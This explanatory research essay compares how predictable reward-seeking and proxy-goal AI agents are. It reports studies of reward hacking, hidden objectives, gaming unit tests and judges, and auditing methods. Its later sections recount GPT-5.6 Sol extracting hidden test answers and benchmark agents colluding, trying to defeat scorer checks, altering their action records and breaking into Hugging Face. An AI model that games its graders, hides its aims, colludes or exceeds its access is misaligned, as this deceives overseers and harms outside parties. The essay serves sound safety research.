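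### Three goals that fit the same training

Suppose that whenever the date-converting agent earned its reward in training, the code was tidy, the user was pleased and the word "passed" appeared on the screen. The analyst thinks the agent wants one of these three outcomes and gives each a probability of one third.

To tell the three goals apart, the analyst needs a situation in which they lead to different actions. For example, suppose a user asks for a one-line fix to a messy old file and wants the rest left alone. There is no test script, but the folder contains a program that always prints "passed". An agent that wants tidy code would clean up the file, one that wants a pleased user would make the fix and stop, and one that wants to see "passed" would run the program.

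No agent is perfectly consistent, so suppose that the user-pleasing agent makes only the fix with probability 0.9, and that each of the others does so with probability 0.1. The analyst runs the test, and the agent makes only the fix. By Bayes' rule,

P(pleased user | fix) = (⅓ × 0.9) / (⅓ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.1 + ⅓ × 0.1) ≈ 0.82

One test has raised the probability of this goal from 0.33 to 0.82. If the next new situation separates the goals equally well, the analyst can expect the user-pleasing action with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 0.75, up from 0.37 before the test. A second, independent test with the same result would raise the probability of the goal to about 0.98.

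This calculation works only if the true goal is on the list. Suppose the agent wants to finish quickly, which also correlated with high scores in training. It makes the one-line fix because that takes the least time, and the analyst becomes 82% confident in a goal the agent doesn't have. The analyst may not notice the mistake until a user asks for something that takes a long time.

The analyst could assign a probability of 0.25 to each of the three listed goals and to "something else", and guess that an agent with an unlisted goal would make the fix half the time. The same test then raises the probability of the user-pleasing goal only to 0.56 and leaves 0.31 on "something else". This represents the uncertainty more fairly, but the analyst can't use "something else" to forecast what the agent will do in the next situation.

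Langosco and colleagues formalize this method. After observing some behavior, they take the probability of a goal to be proportional to its prior probability multiplied by how likely the behavior would be under that goal. They also compare goals with the possibility that the agent has no goal. In a small grid world where the only possible goals were the accessible squares, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that the agent was pursuing a goal when it reliably went to the wrong square, and 0.07 when it had memorized a route and got stuck if started elsewhere.

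In the grid world, the list of possible goals is guaranteed to be complete. In other settings, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to say beforehand which goals are plausible, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments. Some ambiguity doesn't affect the forecast, because two goals that differ only in scale, such as wanting every coin twice as much, always lead to the same choices. Ambiguity matters when two goals lead to the same choices in every situation so far but to different choices in a future one.

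In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It also occasionally noticed the keys it already held, which the game displays in the corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. An analyst might have guessed that the agent would collect extra keys, but few would have listed its attempts to reach keys it already had.

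### Motives that training cannot tell apart

For language models, the behavioral selection model, proposed by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris in 2025, offers a more principled way to list the possible motives. The analyst draws a causal graph of what happens after a model acts in training. The actions earn reward, the reward shapes the updates, and the updates, along with the developers' choice of which model to release, determine what drives the model's behavior in deployment. For each possible motive, the analyst then asks how much the actions it produces would help it survive training and the choice of model.

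Redwood Research describes three families of motives that would survive about equally well: fitness-seekers, schemers, and "kludges". A kludge is a collection of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behavior, such as urges to hardcode test cases and to flatter the user. For a language model, a kludge is probably the most realistic kind of proxy-goal agent, because the model trains on far more varied tasks than running through levels.

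In their ideal forms, all three would behave almost identically in training, including exploiting the grader wherever that scored best, so more training data of the same kind wouldn't help the analyst choose between them. The outcome would depend on which motives the network learns most readily, which can't be determined from the reward function.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives some evidence that models can learn different things from similar training. The researchers fine-tuned two families of open-weight models on one set of exploits, then tested them on others. The Qwen models became much more likely to use the new exploits only when explicitly asked to hack, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models became more likely to use them whether or not they were asked. An analyst who knew only the exploits and the rewards would have had no reason to expect this difference.

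Mallen later clarified that the model leaves out some important influences on an AI system's motives, including the system's own reflection on them, which Mallen thinks might be the main influence. Mallen compares this with people, whose motives depend heavily on culture as well as natural selection. The model also ignores how a motive first arises, which seems a serious gap for forecasting because a motive has to appear before training can favor it.

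Still, the model helps show where a reward-seeker is easier to predict than an agent with an unknown goal. If every motive that survives training leads to the behavior that scored best, the analyst can predict that behavior from the reward process without knowing the motive. This should work for both kinds of agent on tasks like the training tasks, if training was thorough enough to find the high-scoring behavior. Metoyer's agents show how the prediction can fail when it wasn't.

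The two forecasts should differ when the agent meets a new situation that still has a grader. Suppose a company assigns the coding agent to its accounts, where a script gives full reward if two totals match. If the agent is a reward-seeker, the analyst can read the script, notice that changing an entry would make the totals match, and work out when the agent would expect more reward from doing that than from finding the error. The script is less useful for predicting a kludge that hardcodes test cases and flatters users. That agent may treat the totals as another kind of test case, or it may look for the error because none of its habits apply.

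### Finding a goal that nobody has listed

If the analyst can't write a good list of goals, the remaining option is to look for the goal in the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could do this. They gave a language model an objective, trained it to conceal that objective, and asked four teams that didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

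The objective the teams had been looking for was to please reward models, which is very close to reward-seeking. Once auditors know this, they can predict the model's behavior from a list of the features that reward models wrongly favor. This worked even for biases that the researchers had held out when they rewarded the model for exploiting others. The objective also explained the odd habits already known, which would otherwise have seemed unrelated.

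Anthropic later built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it with its training data. Simple methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs failed to reveal the objective. Researchers then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into features that are easier to interpret. A feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited reward-model biases. But they didn't ask teams to audit this model, so we don't know whether the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

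To predict the behavior of a model that seeks a different reward model's approval, the analyst would need a new list of biases. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* uses a language model to propose candidate biases and refine them. This method showed that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often wrongly favored answers with redundant spacing or invented content. If a model seeks this reward model's approval, the analyst should expect both faults to appear even on unfamiliar topics. If the model only picked up a habit of redundant spacing in training, knowing that the reward model also favors invented content may not help the analyst predict its behavior.

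The three successes out of four are encouraging, but they involved only one model. Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each of which they had trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess it. The behaviors included flattering the user and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

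With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another model wrote varied text fragments, and the target model continued them outside its usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the target's activations helped less, and steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

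Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for models that learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know which of these groups the model resembled.

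In many failures, the investigator didn't think of the right hypothesis. One model, when given impossible problems, wrote code that special-cased the tests and presented it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder found features related to input and output formats in competitive programming, which pointed to the right area, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than finding the right one. The Bayesian calculation has the same weakness, since it can only compare goals that someone has already thought of.

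When a tool suggested the right hypothesis, the investigator could often confirm it. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. But when a tool made the model also write the user's messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

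It's unclear how well these rates would carry over to a goal that a model picked up by accident. Ten guesses is generous, and deliberately training a narrow behavior into a model may leave traces that are easier to find. But a more capable investigator might do better. Identifying a behavior also isn't always enough to forecast what the model will do in a new situation. For example, an analyst who knows that a model defers to users who are wrong still doesn't know what it will do when two users disagree.

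The task is easier when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company openly and two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. Five models are too few for a reliable error rate, but the result suggests that an auditor can sometimes find a strong, unconcealed goal from behavior without studying the reward function.

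### Forecasting from the training history

For agents that don't seek reward, Turner suggested working forward from the behavior that past rewards strengthened. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) did this with small neural networks in mazes. Brown and Young trained each agent to find an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of the agents again on a second object. This gave them 108 agents with different training histories. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects. The 276 pairings they used included a color and two shapes the agents had never seen.

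The training rewards didn't determine what an agent should do when it had to choose between two unfamiliar objects. But the agents' choices turned out to be fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. An analyst could therefore watch such an agent make some choices and predict many others without stating its goal in words.

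They then tried to predict the choices from the training history alone. In their model, each color and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its color and shape until the object's value reaches a target. In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. Without those refinements, and with all values starting at zero, each stage of training adds half the gap between the object's value and the target to its color's value and half to its shape's.

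Suppose the target is 4. An agent that trains on red crosses ends up with a value of 2 for red and 2 for crosses. It then trains on red rings. A red ring is already worth 2 because of its color, so training adds only 1 to red and 1 to rings:

| Feature | After red crosses | After red rings as well |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 |
| Cross | 2 | 2 |
| Ring | 0 | 1 |

If this agent now has to choose between a blue cross and a blue ring, the formula predicts that it will choose the cross in about 73% of the cases where it reaches either object, because the cross is worth 1 more. An analyst who read only the latest reward function, which rewards reaching red rings, would probably have predicted the ring.

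The example reproduces three patterns that Brown and Young found in their agents. Values from the first stage persisted after the second, a feature that appeared in both stages gained value, and the new feature gained less because the shared feature already had value. Reversing the order of the stages in the example would reverse the prediction. Training order also affected their agents, though a version of the model that left out the order did almost as well overall. A version that used only the last stage did worse.

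For the full comparison, Brown and Young added agents that had trained with irrelevant objects in the maze, which brought the total to 298. The model used the same 57 fitted parameters for every agent. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages.

So the analyst sometimes has a starting point even when the agent's goal is unknown. But the conditions here were favorable, with many similar agents to learn from and only two relevant features in each object. The experiments used one kind of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once. The model also can't represent a goal such as "go right", because position isn't among its features. A language model goes through many stages of training, and nobody has a short list of the features its goal might depend on.

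Even in mazes, it is hard to know beforehand which features will matter. Brown and Young found that shape generally influenced their agents' choices more than color did. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following color over shape. Both groups used the same algorithm, PPO, to train networks on images of mazes. An analyst who used either group's result to predict the other's would often have been wrong.

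### Which agent is easier to forecast

It would be unfair to compare a reward-seeker that the analyst understands well with a proxy-goal agent that nobody has studied. The ease of each forecast depends on what the analyst already knows:

| Situation | Forecasting a reward-seeker | Forecasting a proxy-goal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar task after thorough training | Use the reward process | Use the reward process |
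| New task, readable grader | Read the new grader and check the agent's grader belief | Find the goal through tests or training history |
| New task, obscure grader | Estimate the grader belief from limited evidence | Use the goal, if already known |

The reward-seeker's clearest advantage is in the middle row. The analyst can make a first forecast for any new task with a readable grader before watching the agent attempt it. With a proxy-goal agent, the analyst first has to discover the goal, and the audits suggest that this often fails.

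Once the analyst knows the goal, a proxy-goal agent can be very predictable. The forecast that the CoinRun agent would keep going right was correct every time it reached the permeable wall, even though its developers wanted it to get the coin. Unlike the forecast for a reward-seeker, this one doesn't need to be revised when a developer changes the grader, at least until further training changes the agent.

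An obscure grader can make a reward-seeker harder to predict than an agent with a simpler goal, even when the analyst knows what each agent wants. Suppose a reward-seeker has to choose between two answers, and the analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that it expects the first to score higher. Even if the agent always acts on that expectation, the analyst can expect to be right only 60% of the time. In the earlier example, a single good test let the analyst predict the proxy-goal agent's behavior with 75% confidence. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

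Forecasting also gets harder as the number of goals grows. The CoinRun agent seems to have had one simple goal, but a kludge could have dozens of narrow ones. The analyst would have to find each of them and work out which one the agent follows when they conflict. A reward-seeking agent would have only one motive, which is much of the reason it appeals to a forecaster.

But a single motive can lead to unfamiliar actions. Mallen expects a capable reward-seeker to find creative new ways to get what it wants, and thinks a kludge is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. The analyst may therefore be able to predict that a reward-seeker will get a high score, but not how. A kludge may do badly on a new task, but through habits the analyst has already seen. A developer who needs to know which files an agent will touch could find the forecast of the kludge's habits more useful.

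Reward-seekers may have another advantage in that developers could change their behavior in a predictable direction. Redwood Research suggests that developers might redirect one "just by describing the new reward function". If a description isn't enough, a small amount of training might be, since the agent mainly has to learn what now earns reward and can work out the rest.

This depends on the agent believing the description. Redwood Research recommends that developers build trust by always telling the truth about rewards, at least in a designated part of the prompt. It doubts that developers could lie for long to an agent that had learned to trust them, even if they stopped training it, because agents that keep learning during deployment would probably discover the lies.

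A successful redirection doesn't prove that the agent wanted reward, because an agent that wants to please the user might follow the same description. Telling the two apart would take a test such as contrastive finetuning. The difference may not matter for the immediate forecast, since both agents do what the description suggests.

To redirect an agent that ignores the description, developers would have to retrain it, and retraining may not replace the old goal. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents learned to value the second object but kept some of their preference for the first. An analyst may therefore have to forecast a retrained proxy-goal agent's behavior from two goals instead of one.

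## When the grader is too complex or opaque to read

Analysts have the clearest advantage in forecasting a reward-seeker when they can read its grader, but much of current language model training uses graders that nobody can read. A neural network that scores essays or medical advice, for example, consists of billions of numbers, with no written rule for an analyst to read.

A complicated or hidden reward process can spoil different parts of the expected-reward calculation.

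### Where the calculation breaks down

If the grader is a neural network, the analyst doesn't know R(x), the reward for an outcome. The analyst can describe two essays exactly and still not know which would score higher. If the developers allow it, the analyst can run the grader on both, but the two scores may be of little help in predicting the score of a different kind of essay.

If the reward has many sources, the analyst may be able to read each one and still not know the total. Suppose the date-converting agent earns 1 for passing its tests and up to 0.3 from a judge of code style, and loses 0.2 whenever a monitor flags it. A shortcut would raise its chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.9, lower its style score by 0.1 and trigger the monitor half the time. Taking the shortcut would raise the agent's expected reward by 0.1. If the monitor's penalty were 0.5, the shortcut would lower it by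 0.05. An analyst who knew what each grader rewarded, but not the weights, couldn't predict the choice. Training in many environments makes prediction harder, because an agent facing an unfamiliar task might expect any of the scoring rules it met in training.

Sometimes the rule is simple, but the analyst can't find the action that maximizes the reward. For example, the grader for a security exercise might check only whether the agent has obtained a secret string from a protected program. To predict how the agent will get the string, the analyst would have to find the program's weakness. An analyst who is worse at this than the agent may be able to predict that the agent will succeed, but not how.

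The agent may not be able to see the grader either. To predict its behavior, the analyst then needs to know what the agent believes about R(x), and those beliefs can be wrong, as o3's speculation about its environments showed. The analyst may learn more from what the agent has read about the grader than from the grader itself.

### Reward models and rubric judges

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which response a person or a rule preferred. They commonly train the network so that its scores R fit

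P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

A response that scores 2 points higher than another should therefore win about 88% of comparisons. The training pairs show which response won but not why. If longer answers usually won because they were more complete, a network that rewards length will fit most of the pairs, and an agent can then raise its score by padding its answers.

A rubric judge is a language model that scores a response against written criteria, such as whether medical advice mentions when to see a doctor. The analyst can read the criteria, so a rubric seems to restore the readable rule. But the score also depends on the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

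J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the real quality of the response, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random error. Researchers have found judges that favor long answers, flattery and responses that contain claims about their own high quality. Such biases can exist even if the rubric mentions none of them. Once an agent does the task about as well as it can, it can raise its expected score further only through B, which the analyst can't read.

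### Predicting how much quality will fall

An analyst who doesn't know what B contains might still predict how much damage it will do. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that as a model trains against an imperfect reward model, the measured reward keeps rising, while true quality improves for a time and then falls. They could fit a curve to the rise and fall in true quality.

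A simple curve with this shape is

Q(d) = d(a − bd)

where Q is the gain in true quality, d is how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and a and b are constants to fit. Suppose a developer measures a gain of 0.9 at d = 1 and 1.6 at d = 2. Then a is 1 and b is 0.1, so quality should peak at d = 5 and be back where it started at d = 10. But if the second measurement had come out at 1.7, the predicted peak would move from 5 to 9.5. A developer needs accurate early measurements of true quality to make this forecast, and these are hard to get on the tasks that need a reward model in the first place.

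More recent results suggest that the shape of the curve also depends on the exploit. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tracked measured reward and true performance while training the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B in three settings. When the model could earn more reward by padding its answers, performance peaked early and then declined, much as in the older work. When it could earn more by agreeing with mistaken users, reward and performance rose together for a long time before separating. When it could game unit tests, performance collapsed as soon as it discovered how, and ended below its level before reinforcement learning. A curve fitted to early training would probably have given little warning of that collapse.

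### A judge with a planted bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows B, so it's hard to tell whether a forecast failed because the analyst misread the judge or because the model didn't follow the reward. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a bias themselves. They used two judges, both running on the language model Qwen3.5-27B. One scored each response against the rubric. The other returned b = 1 if the response contained a chosen feature and b = 0 if it didn't. The reward was

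J_biased = J_clean + 0.5 · b

The feature was a particular choice of words, a warm tone, praise for the response itself, or a fixed three-part format. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in eight runs, one for each feature on each of two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests instruction-following, and HealthBench, which covers medical questions.

In six of the eight runs, the model hacked the reward, which climbed while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two, it didn't learn to exploit the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced those features too rarely to discover that they earned extra reward. An analyst who read the whole reward function would have had no reason to single out these two runs, since the bonus was the same in all eight.

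To date the start of hacking, the researchers looked for the first step at which the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature both passed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the step that came up most often. The results ranged from step 68 to step 478, and a measurement from the first 60 steps partly anticipated them. This was an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a good response divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one:

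| Dataset and planted feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Hacking begins at step | Auditing agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |

Within each dataset, hacking began later when the ratio was lower, probably because training strengthens a feature along with the good responses it often accompanies. The ratio indicates the order in which hacking begins, but not at what step. Ratios of 0.86 and 0.91 on different datasets went with onsets 210 steps apart. The analyst also has to know which feature to count, and with a real judge they usually don't.

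Once hacking began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every run except the one with the three-part format. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the three-part format in 66% of attempts and the others in 95% to 100%. A developer could run this check before training to estimate how quickly a model would exploit a known bias, though the evidence that it works comes from a single slow run.

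The damage varied widely too. The model scored 42.8 on the HealthBench test before training and 47.4 after training with the clean judge. It scored 36.1 when trained with the bonus for self-praise, 44.4 with the bonus for words, and 43.2 with the bonus for tone. The last two models improved slightly on the starting score even though they hacked their judge. All three bonuses were worth 0.5, so an analyst couldn't have predicted how much harm each would do from its size.

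### Finding the bias from training logs

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which an auditing agent had to find the onset without knowing what the researchers had planted. The agent could see each step's prompts, responses, total scores and rubrics, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compared early responses with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, measured how common the shortcut was at several points in training, and then searched more closely around the point where it became more common.

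The best version, which ran on the language model Qwen3.5-plus, detected hacking in all six runs and dated its onset with an average error of 20 steps. Its largest error, 82 steps, was on the format run, where hacking increased so gradually that the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on which of the researchers' thresholds was used. General-purpose coding agents also detected hacking in all six runs but dated its onset less accurately. Two simpler monitors read the model's reasoning at 16 fixed points without comparing them, and both missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs.

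Most of the auditing agent's mistakes were about what the shortcut was. In the HealthBench run that rewarded certain words, the model learned to end with phrases like "feel free". The agent cited that phrase as evidence but classified the shortcut as inflated length. In the tone run, it reported padding with commentary about the answer. For a forecaster, these errors are more serious than being off by a few steps. An analyst who concludes that the judge rewards length will expect long answers on the next task, but the model may write short ones with a friendly closing line.

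In an exploratory run on a different language model, the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and placed the onset at step 631 instead of step 116. Wang and colleagues tested the detectors only on the six runs that hacked, so we don't know how often they would raise a false alarm. Each judge had one planted bias, whereas a real judge may have dozens that interact.

Even a perfect auditing agent of this kind can't forecast the first hack, because it works from responses the model has already given. But once it has correctly identified what a judge overvalues, an analyst can use that to predict how the next model trained with the same judge will behave.

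### Reading the reward model from the inside

Beigi and colleagues look for exploits before the main training begins. They keep the reward model fixed and train two other networks against each other. One, the hacker, is a language model that tries to score highly. The other, the auditor, reads the reward model's activations just before they become a score, and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The hacker's reward is

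R + 0.5 · log A

minus a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language. Since log A falls steeply as A approaches zero, the hacker does best with responses that fool both the reward model and the auditor. The auditor trains on the exploits the hacker finds, so the hacker has to keep looking for new ones.

Developers then train the model they actually want, multiplying its reward by A², where A is the auditor's rating, or by A³ for test gaming. With A², a response rated 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one rated 0.2 keeps 4%.

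The reward model's activations contain information that its score leaves out. Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits, all of which the reward model had scored above 0.85. The average was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits, so the score alone barely distinguished them. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34. The auditor, which reads the activations, gave averages of 0.89 and 0.21.

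The researchers also tried using the hacker's exploits to retrain the reward model instead of using the auditor. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | Training with the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a mistaken user | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
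| Games the unit tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The auditor reduced all three kinds of exploit without making the model less useful. On held-out coding tests, for example, the model solved 38.4% of problems, compared with 37.1% after ordinary training. The retrained reward model is more informative for forecasting. The developers had trained the grader to reject a large collection of known exploits, yet the model still gamed the tests in almost a third of cases. An analyst who assumed the hacker had found every exploit would have forecast far less gaming.

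The hacker is more useful than the auditor for predicting a reward-seeker, because it produces examples of responses that score well without being good. The auditor can flag a response that looks like an exploit, but it doesn't show how the exploit works, and its flags depend on having seen similar exploits. One measure of its accuracy is the probability that it rates a random genuine response above a random exploit, where 0.5 is chance. This was 0.79 to 0.84 on the kind of exploit it had trained on. When the auditor trained on flattery and was tested on padding, or the reverse, it was 0.75 to 0.77, but it fell to between 0.55 and 0.62 when either the training or the test, but not both, involved gaming unit tests.

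Beigi and colleagues also report that the auditor misclassified only about 4% to 9% of genuine responses and exploits. Error rates that low imply a probability of at least 0.85, which is higher than the best of those figures, so the two measurements presumably come from different sets of responses. The lower figures are safer to rely on when the grader is unfamiliar.

In another of their results, a hacker trained only on gaming the code grader also became more sycophantic. It gave in to mistaken users 58.7% of the time instead of 36.2%, although nothing had rewarded it for this. An analyst forecasting from the code grader alone would have missed this change. A reward-seeker might behave this way if it expected agreement to score well, but the researchers didn't test for that motive.

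The method also needs a fixed reward model and access to its internals. An analyst inside the company may have both, but outsiders rarely do. If the people who supplied the preferences liked flattery, a reward model that rewards flattery has learned its data correctly, so the auditor may have nothing to detect.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

Two cases from 2026 allow a rougher test on large models with graders that weren't built for an experiment. In each case, we can ask what an analyst who had audited the grader would have predicted about the agents' aim, their methods and the scale of their actions.

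METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended heavily on how METR treated cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
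|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model's submissions exposed information about hidden tests, and in another, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

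An analyst who audited these scorers would have found that they relied on hidden tests and answers, and that an agent would score better if it could see them. The analyst could then have predicted that the agent would try to get access to them. Predicting how would have required a separate audit of each environment, because the method depended on what that environment left exposed.

How often a model will cheat is even harder to predict from the scorer. METR detected cheating in one model at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Other models cheated less under METR's rules, so the scorer alone can't explain the rate. METR also thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

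If GPT-5.6 Sol wanted a high score and knew that detected cheating would count as failure, we would expect it to have cheated only where it thought it would escape detection or had little chance of succeeding honestly. METR was testing capability, not alignment, and its post doesn't establish what the model believed or wanted. The cheating could have come from a mistaken belief about the grader, habits formed in training, or a desire to finish the task by any means.

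OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post. According to METR, their review didn't change its conclusions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research.

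The agents were attempting a security benchmark called ExploitGym. Each had to obtain a secret string, called a flag, from a protected program by using one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken that way, so many agents had an impossible task.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs. These flags would have passed if submitted, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained them. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained improperly. They spent days trying to defeat this nonexistent check.

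OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records showing how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive seemed to be learning about the scorer rather than stealing answers.

An analyst who read the real scorer correctly would have predicted that a reward-seeker would submit the flag and stop, and would have been badly wrong. Someone who instead read the ExploitGym paper and asked what an agent would conclude from it could have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would try to make an improper flag look legitimate. This is the clearest case here for starting from what the agent believes about the grader instead of from the grader itself.

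Even that analyst would have had little reason to predict that the agents would turn to Hugging Face. It was one of many places that might have stored information about the benchmark, and the agents tried other approaches first. The analyst also couldn't have predicted the scale from the scorer or the paper, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents together, some with enough budget to run for days, and the software they shared happened to let them exchange messages.

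| Forecast | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Predictable from the scorer | Predictable only from the agents' beliefs about the scorer |
| Route | Required an audit of each environment | Very hard to predict |
| Scale | Not predictable from the scorer | Not predictable from the scorer |

These judgments benefit from hindsight. The relevant feature of a scorer, or the relevant page of a paper, is much easier to pick out after seeing what the agents did.

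### Did the agents want reward?

Some of what the agents did is hard to explain if each of them only wanted reward for its own episode. Several risked ruining their own task by taking part in experiments to gain information for the others. Some of these agents expected the scorer to reject them anyway because their records already showed the improper flag, and other agents used this argument to recruit them. Since these agents expected no reward either way, a slight inclination to help could have decided what they did.

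That explanation doesn't cover every case. Just before finishing, some agents arranged for the others to receive information about the scorer after the senders' own runs had ended. This put the senders' own results at risk and couldn't benefit them. One of them described it as altruistic, and the expected-reward calculation fits its behavior badly. Another agent canceled a similar plan because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit, which fits the calculation well.

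One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have been helping out of habit, or because they expected cooperation to earn reward. The investigators didn't examine how training had produced the behavior.

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions. They seemed unconcerned about their written reasoning, although a scorer that read the full record would have seen it. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but one possibility they raise is that the agents never learned to worry about a grader reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If so, an analyst who knew which parts of the agents' output had affected reward in training could have predicted which parts they would try to disguise.

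The agents' motive is inferred from what they wrote, and the official account of it has already changed. The technology news site The Decoder reported OpenAI's earlier explanation that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. An analyst who had predicted that the agents would steal answers would have seemed right under the first account and mostly wrong under the second.

The second account isn't certain either. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the incident, and nearly all the rest were copies of an unreleased research model.

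### Querying the grader

None of these methods makes an opaque grader readable, but an analyst with access to it can query it as often as they like. To test whether it rewards self-praise, for example, they can take 200 responses, add a sentence of self-praise to each, and compare the scores with and without it. If the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.3, the average will be accurate to within about 0.04. In the experiment with planted biases, this comparison would have shown a bonus of about 0.5 before training began.

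The analyst still has to think of testing self-praise. A search like the one Beigi and colleagues ran can suggest features that no person has thought of, if its designers give it the right objective. The hacker reached a verified exploit yield of 0.71 when they rewarded it for evading the auditor. The yield fell to 0.44 when they gave the hacker the same reward as the model they were protecting, because genuinely good responses also earned that reward and the hacker began to produce more of them.

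With a proxy-goal agent, the analyst has no separate grader to test. The agent's goal is somewhere in the network that produces its behavior, so the analyst can only question or examine the agent, which may be hiding the goal. Such investigations often failed in AuditBench. A fixed reward model, by contrast, gives the same text the same score whether the text comes from an auditor or from a model in training.

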